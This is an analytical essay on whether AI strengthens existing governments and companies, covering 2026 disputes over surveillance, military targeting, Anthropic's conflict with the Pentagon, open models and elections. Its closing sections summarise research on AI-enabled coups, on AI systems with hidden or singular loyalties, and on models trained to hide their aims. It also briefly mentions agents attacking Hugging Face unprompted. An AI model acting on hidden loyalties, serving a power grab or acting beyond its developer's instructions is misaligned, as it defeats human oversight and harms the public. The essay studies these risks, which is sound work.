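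This claim about what AI is doesn't imply that power will stay where it is. Farrell and colleagues point out that print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the 18th and 19th centuries. They expect AI to create winners and losers, and they worry that its concentrated ownership will let a few companies take the benefits and leave others worse off. But they reject the idea that large models are on their way to becoming rivals of humanity. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a "category error" to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

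O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) argues that predictions of superintelligence are a "strategy for power". In his view, the leaders of AI companies warn of a terrible danger and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it, which helps them attract money and avoid democratic control. Power is therefore already moving from the public to companies, and he describes the result as feudal, with a small corporate elite making decisions for everyone else.

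In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Nicholas Grossman (2026) focuses mainly on harm and argues that many of AI's problems come from people who overrate it. His examples include an American strike on an Iranian school, which he blames on over-reliance on AI targeting, and an insurer's alleged use of an error-prone model to deny claims. He also describes Israeli officers who felt less responsible for killing civilians when a machine had picked the target.

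Grossman may be right that people are responsible for these harms, but it does not follow that power will stay with its current holders. If a general used AI to overthrow an elected government, people would have done all the harm, and power would still have changed hands. Conversely, OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack did not put the agents in charge of anything. Evidence that people misuse AI therefore does little to show that today's governments and companies will keep their power.

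### Ownership without control

The first premise assumes that an owner can make an AI system do what the owner wants. But ownership is a legal relation that doesn't guarantee control even over people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the company's head, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company but had no formal control over its board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan uses this episode to show that money mattered more than the company's stated mission. Under the reversal test, the board also did not hold the power its rules gave it, because its decision did not stand.

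The studies of city computing could assume that people controlled the machines. A payroll program might contain errors, but it didn't make plans, so the only question was which officials would benefit. AI agents do make plans, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so for them the first premise needs evidence that could not have existed in the 1970s.

Farrell and colleagues would reply that large models are not agents. In 2025 they wrote that the models "simply sample and generate text and images" and that making them larger would not change this. That description of what AI can do is now out of date. Companies use such models for long tasks, and one model found the core of Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Whether the models have goals in the way that people do is a separate and harder question, but an owner can lose control of a system that makes effective plans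 whether or not it has such goals.

Their comparison also doesn't rule out a loss of control over AI, since people fail to control markets and bureaucracies even though nobody thinks these are conscious. Farrell and colleagues mention the 2008 financial crisis, before which central banks had reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to growing instability in the housing market. The central banks kept their legal powers throughout. An AI system could likewise be a social technology with no wish to rule and still produce results that its owners could not prevent.

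### Cheap models and unequal resources

The second premise is stronger, because most things that turn a technology into power can't be copied like software. Agre made this point about the early internet, which many people thought would make individuals as powerful as large organisations because it treated every computer on the network alike. Companies with famous brands still won more customers, larger firms could still spread their costs more widely, and politicians still needed recognition and long-standing personal contacts.

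Open models test the premise for AI. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it without asking permission. A small group can then have much the same software as a ministry, but not its files, its police or its right to collect taxes. The group may also be able to afford only a few copies of the model, while the ministry runs thousands.

This inequality does not protect incumbents from everything. Suppose a government employs 1,000 skilled hackers and a gang has 5, and AI lets each of them do the work of 20. The government still has 200 times the gang's hacking capacity. But the gang can now do the work of 100 hackers, so if shutting down a hospital network takes the work of 50, it has gained the ability to do that. The gang still can't govern, because nobody has to obey it once the hospital's computers are working again. Open models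 may therefore do more to make incumbents less secure than to replace them. A frightened government may respond with more surveillance, which would increase its power over everyone.

### Who chooses what to build

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described a case that supports the third premise. American factories had two ways to automate machine tools after the Second World War. In one, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements so that it could repeat them. In the other, programmers wrote the instructions away from the shop floor. Noble argued that the second won partly because managers wanted to take control of the work from machinists, and because the US Air Force paid for its development. On his account, incumbents had shaped the technology before anyone could measure its effects.

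In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar choice in AI. They argue that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power in an "engineering elite", and that researchers could instead build systems that help people cooperate, as Wikipedia does. People outside that elite already have some influence over these choices. O'Sullivan reports that unions have negotiated rules on using software to manage workers, and that Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand have set their own rules for data about their communities.

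Incumbents can also choose badly, or a newcomer can force them to change. Kraemer and King accept that information technology helped to upset whole industries. Dell, a relative newcomer, began building personal computers to order, and older firms had to copy it. Amazon and eBay forced similar changes in retailing. Kraemer and King attribute the contrast with government to competition. A badly run computer maker can lose its customers in a few years, whereas a tax office has no rival. But even in business, many companies that set out to overturn an industry disappeared when the dot-com boom ended.

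OpenAI complicates the prediction that incumbents will win. It was founded in 2015, and by the time of O'Sullivan's essay some estimates valued it at $500 billion. If it counts as a newcomer, AI has already brought a new organisation close to the centre of power. Calling it an incumbent because it is powerful now would make the prediction true by definition, since anyone who replaces an incumbent becomes one. The reinforcement view can be tested only if we specify in advance which governments and companies we mean and until what date they should remain in charge.

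### The printing press and the Catholic Church

The printing press, which reached European cities in the decades after 1450, is the best-known case of a technology that helped bring down an incumbent. The Catholic Church was an early customer, and Johannes Gutenberg printed its indulgences, certificates that promised relief from punishment for sins. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his writings across Germany.

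Protestantism might have done well in cities with presses because rich, literate towns attracted both printers and religious reformers. The economist Jared Rubin tried to separate these causes in *Printing and Protestants* (2014). He used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, because printers spread outwards from there. A city near Mainz was more likely to get an early press, whatever its people's religious views. Rubin estimated that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. This method works only if being near Mainz did not make cities more Protestant in some other way.

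The Church could no longer enforce its decisions in much of Europe. A Church council condemned the reformer Jan Hus in 1415, and he was burned at the stake. When the Pope excommunicated Luther in 1521, Luther went on writing for another 25 years. But he survived largely because the ruler of Saxony protected him, and Protestant princes later took over Church lands and much of the Church's authority. These princes already held power, so printing had helped one kind of incumbent defeat another, and ordinary people in Protestant states still had to obey a ruler they had not chosen.

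This history fits Agre's version better than the reinforcement view. Discontent with the Church and rivalry between popes and princes were older than printing, and the press amplified them. The Church owned presses and used them early, but this did not save it. Luther's protest came nearly 70 years after Gutenberg's first work, so a study of printing in 1476 modeled on the one of American cities in 1976 would probably have found the Church using the press to strengthen its position.

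### Does talk of takeover distract people from present harms?

Many who hold some form of the reinforcement view also criticize warnings of AI takeover as a distraction. Farrell and colleagues write that stories about superintelligent agents distract from AI's real problems. Grossman thinks the risk of extinction deserves some attention, but that apocalyptic fantasies are a "useful distraction" for people who oppose the ordinary regulation of new technology. O'Sullivan contrasts the debate about future machines with the software that already dictates the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and with the moderators traumatized by viewing violent material so that AI can learn to filter it.

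The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Across the experiments, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about a threat to humanity's existence.

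This is good evidence against the idea that the public has room for only one worry about AI. But the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. They did not follow participants through years of news coverage or examine legislators, regulators or research funders. O'Sullivan's charge is largely about scarce resources such as a regulator's inspectors, and an inspector assigned to one problem is unavailable for another.

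O'Sullivan's evidence for the distraction claim comes from policy. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned discrimination and workers' rights but placed its firmest duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks. These examples show where some governments directed their efforts, but to establish distraction he would also need to show that the same governments would otherwise have protected warehouse workers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost eleven months before O'Sullivan's essay appeared, and workers did not gain stronger protection as a result.

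A related charge is that fear of takeover serves AI companies. Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes corporate warnings about the end of humanity as a way to win favourable regulation. Such warnings can help a company because they make its product sound immensely powerful, and because strict rules may be easier for a rich company to meet than for a new competitor. Even a general slowdown, which Amodei has called for, might protect the companies already ahead.

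But the charge fits some of the people who give these warnings much better than others. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and MIRI wants companies to stop building superintelligence altogether, which would destroy much of what their investors are paying for. Denying the danger can serve people in power just as well. When Trump called it a hoax, he also argued that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. A warning that benefits the person giving it can still be true, though the benefit is a reason to check the evidence.

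### Complaints about refusing AI and about calling it normal

*The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left has largely refused to take AI seriously, though it names Senator Bernie Sanders as an exception among left-wing politicians. Kagan-Kans traces this refusal to the belief that language models only guess the next word. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues popularised a version of this belief in 2021 by calling such models "stochastic parrots", and the writer Cory Doctorow speaks of a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans found much the same claim in four left-wing magazines. He thinks it was perhaps defensible in 2023 but no longer is. He argues that people may have good reasons to dislike AI, but that they will not be able to do anything about it if they ignore it.

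The belief that AI is nearly useless is hard to reconcile with the fear that it will make the powerful stronger. If AI were nearly useless, employers and police forces would gain little by using it. Grossman's insurer illustrates one way to hold both positions. A model that wrongly denies claims can save an insurer money because of its errors, and it gives the company something to blame. But this covers only a small part of what incumbents could do with AI. A critic who assumes that AI systems don't work will be badly prepared for a government or company that uses them effectively.

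Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, objects in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) to the phrase that Narayanan and Kapoor use for AI. She shares their doubts about superintelligence, and complains that people who predict doom leave society no ability to respond. But she thinks the word "normal" implies that technology always moves in one direction, which people call progress. Drawing on Noble, she argues that scientists and engineers have to meet the requirements of companies and governments to do their work. In her view, people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both tell the public to accept what is coming, and she insists that the public can refuse.

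Watters concedes that her reading may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is, because Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep AI under control and do not ask the public to accept whatever comes. Her objection is stronger against the word "normal" than against their argument. Electricity and the railways were normal technologies in their sense, and people fought for decades over who should own them and what the owners could charge. Calling AI normal leaves open whether an employer will use it to monitor warehouse workers, and whether anyone consulted those workers.

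## Who has gained power from AI so far

By December 2026, people had fought over AI in courts and elections and had used it to fight wars. Many of these contests had at least a provisional winner. We can apply the reversal test to each contest by asking whose decision stood when the parties disagreed. Some answers are uncertain because governments and companies keep important facts secret.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

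The most careful measurements concern facial recognition, a technology older than ChatGPT. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether it helped local governments in China control protest. According to ScienceBlog, the economists used a database of world events to identify 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and examined nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, its government tended to buy more facial recognition systems, along with high-resolution cameras.

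It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because governments that expect trouble may buy the most cameras. A simple comparison could therefore make cameras look like a cause of protest. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* explains that the economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but doesn't depend on the police budget. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that had not. The companies that won the contracts also gained, because they went on to develop more products, including some for commercial customers.

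The local governments' decisions stood, and people who objected to them found it harder to gather. But the Communist Party had already ruled China for more than sixty years when these purchases began, so the study is evidence that AI can help an incumbent stay in power, not that it changes who rules. The count of unrest also depends on news reports. If the places with the most cameras also controlled the press more tightly, some protests there may have gone unreported.

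In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite surveillance cameras, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. It had other reasons to do so, since the rules were damaging the economy and no longer contained the virus.

Police in democracies use the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, draws on material about live facial recognition in Britain and surveillance in Xinjiang, China. Cameras can do the same job in both places, but nobody in Xinjiang can expect to challenge their use in court and win. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, did so in Britain in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The force had to change its rules before it could use the technology again.

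### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also have to get AI from the companies that make it, and in 2026 Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

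When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it typically gives to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The label restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national security risk (Press Rundown,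 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

Anthropic refused to supply Claude without limits, and the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted. The Pentagon decided to shut Anthropic out, and that decision mostly stood after the September ruling. Neither side could force the other to agree. Being shut out hurt Anthropic, but the company could bear the loss. Less than two months after losing in court, it raised about 400 times the contract's value by selling shares.

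Anthropic's refusal had less effect on what the military did. In June 2026 the Trump administration told a court that it had used Grok, a model from one of Elon Musk's companies, in strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). A buyer with several suppliers can avoid the conditions that one of them sets. But if one company had a model far better than all the others and the military could not do without it, that company's terms might bind a government, at least until the government seized the company.

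### The request to pause cryptography research

A second dispute between the US government and AI companies took place almost entirely in private. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

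The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, asked them to pause this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so. It reports that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work nearly stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it says that the two companies have restricted access to the findings and warns that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

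If the Reuters sources are right, the NSA got what it wanted without a new law or a court order. But it did not overrule any company that agreed with its request. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that who sees such work and when is "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". Some researchers were frustrated, but their employers had the final say over what they worked on. We have not seen a company refuse, so we don't know whether the NSA could stop one that did.

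VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before their release, in what he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A government that can keep a finished model off the market has a veto over these companies' core business. The secrecy also matters for the reversal test, because Congress and the courts can't undo a decision they don't know about.

At least one company head had asked for a public version of that veto. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) proposed in June that the most advanced models should have to pass safety tests, as aircraft do, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail. Anthropic was therefore fighting one part of the government over the use of its models while asking for the government to have more authority over their release. These positions are consistent, because a company can want the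 state to be able to stop a dangerous product without wanting to help the state watch its citizens.

The NSA is considering formal rules that could require security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, limit how ordinary customers can use AI for cryptography, and give the agency the first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The American government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects it to fail again because foreign companies will do any research that Americans are barred from doing.

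One of Reuters' sources made a similar point, saying that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If a rival keeps working through a 60-day pause, a 90-day lead shrinks to 30 days. The NSA may therefore be able to make American companies stop without achieving its goal of keeping others from getting these methods.

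### The Iran war and the school in Minab

Armies have gone further than most organisations in letting software prepare life-and-death decisions. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, a program built on Palantir technology, combines intelligence from many sources. It identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

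On that first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. The main cause is fairly well established. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which two people with knowledge of the matter confirmed that a preliminary inquiry pointed to the US military and an intelligence error. Sources told Egypt Independent that officers had believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and that their information was years out of date. The US military's Central Command received the findings of a further investigation in April, but the Pentagon had not published any of them by late November.

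People disagree about how much Maven contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not the finding of an inquiry. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Bloomberg's sources also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

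Three sources told CNN that the military's software for developing targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If their account is correct, the officials accepted the software's targets but overrode its alerts, which complicates the story of officers who trusted a machine too much.

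Software can affect the outcome of a military operation even when a person decides whether to attack. In an earlier case, during the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two farm workers on their way home died and a third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm.

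Dahl's test compares what happened with what would have happened anyway. By that test, Maven made a very large difference, because nobody would have attacked a vehicle they hadn't seen. But the commander could have held fire, and Maven could not make the attack go ahead without an order. It affected the decision in the same way as a false report from a scout would have.

This answer is less comforting when officers have little time. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each. Fifty officers working 12 hours each would have 36 minutes per target. Many targets must also have been ready before the war began. So the time for each decision depends on how many people the high command assigns, how early they start and how fast it wants to strike.

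Over-reliance on AI therefore moves decisions mostly from junior officers and analysts to their superiors. The people in charge chose to strike a thousand targets in a day and accepted the errors that came with that pace. If nobody examined recent pictures of the school, it would be misleading to say that an officer or a machine chose to bomb a school. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

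Central Command later tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The command could change the software's role when it wanted to, as we would expect if it held power over the software. Whether the change makes strikes safer depends on the information the AI checks against, since a second program that relies on the same old photographs is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

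Dependence on AI could become more dangerous if it reaches senior leaders. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, describes an intelligence report by a human analyst who had relied on false claims from an AI model. An officer can refuse to strike a target and a president can refuse to go to war, but the ability to refuse is little protection if they believe something false. The model in this case was apparently just wrong, but a system that supplied false reports to bring about a war would be exercising power over the president, even though every order still came from a human.

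AI has also done less for America's power over Iran than the number of strikes suggests, because destroying more buildings does not necessarily make a government do what it otherwise wouldn't. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day and had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. But his son replaced him, and nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and few oil tankers used the Strait of Hormuz because of the danger. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

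### A trillion-dollar newcomer

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it. After one day of trading it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that day's closing price, its founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held shares worth $433 billion. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion, according to a chart reproduced in Herbst's *Fourteen to One* (2026).

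The average stake was therefore about $80 million, against less than $10,000 for each of those families. The founders alone accounted for $163 billion, which raised the average. Net worth is property minus debts, so the families' total is low partly because many of them owe nearly as much as they own. The shares fell by 8.5% the next day, which put the families slightly ahead again. The comparison is still informative, but it only covers wealth. To turn wealth into power over other people, someone has to spend it on things such as lobbying, news organisations or elections, and the other side may still win.

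Older companies are spending even larger sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The figure covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases that run for up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. All five were rich and influential before ChatGPT appeared. Three of them, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, have agreed to invest in Anthropic and rent computers to it, so they profit when it grows.

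Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a fair test of the view that AI strengthens existing power has to count it as a newcomer. But it has joined the older companies more than it has replaced them, and it has done so with a great deal of funding from them.

Anthropic is also a new holder of power, but only over some decisions. It decides what one of the world's most capable AI systems will and won't do for its customers, and it maintained its refusal when the Pentagon objected. But it could not make the Pentagon keep buying under those conditions, and it reportedly stopped a line of research because a government agency asked. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can therefore have power over its products and market while remaining subject to the state on security. Nobody at Anthropic had such power five years ago.

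### Voters

In November 2026, voters had their first large chance to vote directly on the AI boom. Ballots in 10 states included 41 measures on data centres, most of them to restrict construction. By the next day, with most results in, the industry had won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Herbst. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

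These votes are the clearest case so far of ordinary people overruling some of the richest companies in the world. A company that a town has refused must build elsewhere, sue, or persuade the state government to overrule the town. Usually it can build elsewhere, so forty refusals hardly slow an industry that can choose among thousands of places. They would matter far more if places with enough electricity became scarce. A ban on data centres also doesn't stop offices in the town from replacing their clerks with software that runs elsewhere.

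On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). It found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour stricter safety rules did well. This is some evidence that the new fortunes do not simply buy elections, though it comes from only one election.

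A new AI law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. So the election result lets voters' representatives conduct investigations and block laws they dislike, but not yet make the rules they want. The election also showed that voters can hold a government responsible for how it uses AI even though they don't control the technology. O'Connor notes that Trump and the vice-president, JD Vance, acknowledged that the war in Iran had probably contributed to their party's losses.

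### Attackers and open models

People without political office or much money have also gained some power from AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is about an eightfold increase in the daily rate, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Officials think many of the breaches involved AI but have not established how many.

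An attacker who locks a company's files and collects a ransom has power in Dahl's sense, because the victim does something they would not otherwise have done. That power usually ends when the victim pays or restores the files from a copy. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. For now, many victims could defend themselves with methods they already have, but attackers gain most against organisations that can't afford these defences, such as small hospitals and schools.

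The spread of open models has also changed the position of companies that buy AI. A report published on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two US House committees lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among American firms that use Chinese models. These models work well and are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs call the trend a security risk and want to bar such models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

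A firm that downloads a model depends less on its developer, which can't later raise the price, change the rules or cut off access to that copy. If the Pentagon had run Claude this way, Anthropic could have objected to how it was used but couldn't have withdrawn it. American buyers who can turn to Chinese models also depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic, but if they use those models, they rely on software whose training they didn't see and can't fully check. A developer that hid a flaw in its model might influence thousands of companies, even though it couldn't give them orders.

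The committee chairs warn that removing Chinese models would take years once firms have built products on them. Their proposed ban would reach contractors and infrastructure operators, but it would do little about copies already on private computers around the world, and criminals would ignore it. The NSA can ask three American companies to stop a line of research because it knows where they are, but nobody can ask the same of everyone who has downloaded a model.

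### Systems that people can still switch off

All these disputes were between people. The Pentagon had to deal with Anthropic's lawyers when it wanted Claude out of its systems, but Claude itself did not resist. Maven did not resist either when Central Command changed its role. These cases therefore provide very little evidence about what to do with an AI system that does resist.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closest to an exception, because the agents did something their developer had not asked for. But it was not a contest over who would control OpenAI, and the agents were far weaker than the systems that people fear could take over. Even if every contest so far had ended with one government or company prevailing over another, that would be weak evidence about a superintelligence that could copy itself, deceive its owners and plan for years.

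We can learn more from these cases about how people behave while they still have a choice. In the Minab case, according to CNN's sources, officials skipped a check that their own software had recommended because they were in a hurry. With a more capable system, they would have more reason to trust it and less time to examine each recommendation. An off switch helps only if someone is willing to stop the work to use it, and the pressure to keep going in a war or a race between companies was already strong when the software had no aims of its own.

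## How a small group could use AI to seize power

If a president or the head of a company used obedient AI systems to take over a country, those systems would follow orders throughout, and an off switch would give no protection if that same person controlled it. AI would still be an instrument of power, as the reinforcement view holds, but someone new would hold that power. People who argue about whether AI will turn on its owners can easily miss this danger, because the AI does what its owner intends. People who expect today's institutions to keep control of their tools can miss it too.

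The person who seizes power might already hold office. An elected president shares power with a parliament, courts and voters, who can all reverse some of the president's decisions. If their votes and rulings stop having any effect, the president has taken power from all of them while staying in the same office.

The most detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize power is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. By late 2026, AI was much closer to surpassing the best human hackers than to replacing soldiers.

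### Why plotters have needed so many people

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the elite units chosen for the assault refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

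Davidson and colleagues argue that power is spread through society because people can refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can stay in their barracks, resign or strike.

A coup needs few active participants. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups succeeded because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. A soldier's choice depends heavily on what he expects other soldiers to do, so plotters try to make their success look inevitable. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, and coup attempts are rare.

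A plot involving many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who learns of it has a 1% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. With ten people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 1,000 people, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Refusing an order doesn't always prevent it from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and other units carried out the crackdown. Still, a plotter usually can't know in advance how many people will refuse, and this uncertainty discourages many attempts.

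AI that did the work of soldiers and officials could remove much of a leader's uncertainty about whether an order would be obeyed. If copies of one model staffed a whole ministry, they would probably all respond to an order in much the same way, so the leader could try it on one copy in private before giving it to the rest.

### AI that obeys one leader

Davidson and colleagues use the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems that serve one person or small group. They don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will press for systems that obey the law. But even leaders with no plan to seize power have ordinary reasons to want loyal systems. A head of state who commands the armed forces can argue that machines should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do.

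It is also hard to specify what a lawful system should do. Orders, laws and moral rules can conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the highest court may give opposite instructions. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robots because it fears a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, although no one built them for a coup.

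Dictators have a particular reason to want such systems, as Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a summary of an article co-written with the security expert Bruce Schneier. The generals best at winning wars are also best placed to overthrow the ruler, so dictators have tended to choose subordinates for loyalty over talent, and their states have governed badly as a result. AI might help dictators watch their subordinates more closely or replace them.

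Gunitsky doubts that replacing officials with AI would make a ruler safe. He retells a fable by Stanisław Lem about a king who has his ministers, court and family killed. The king then has himself extended mechanically through his capital until he and the kingdom are one machine. Nobody is left to betray him, but when he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him. Similarly, a ruler who replaced ten thousand officials with one model would still depend on that model and on whoever trained it.

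AI may also be worse at repression than rulers hope. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for authoritarians, although people often see it as a sure solution. Repression can create a weakness because people who fear the state hide their opinions, so a system that learns from what they write may be bad at finding those who would rebel.

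### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the leader of an AI company would be most likely to arrange this, though a government official or a foreign state might try. Buyers who had checked that the system obeyed the law would then be wrong about how it would behave in a crisis.

In experiments, researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. It also took a lot of technical work, so a company leader could hardly have arranged it in a major model without employees noticing. That protection would weaken if AI systems took over building new AI systems, because fewer people would see how each model was made. A hidden loyalty in one generation might also carry over to the next.

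Detection of hidden loyalties should improve too. In one experiment, several teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Whether hidden loyalties become a serious danger may therefore depend on how much developers let independent auditors see.

### Access to the strongest systems

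If a small group alone had AI far better than everyone else's, it would not need either kind of loyalty throughout the state. It might use that AI to plan a political campaign, break into military computers or design new weapons.

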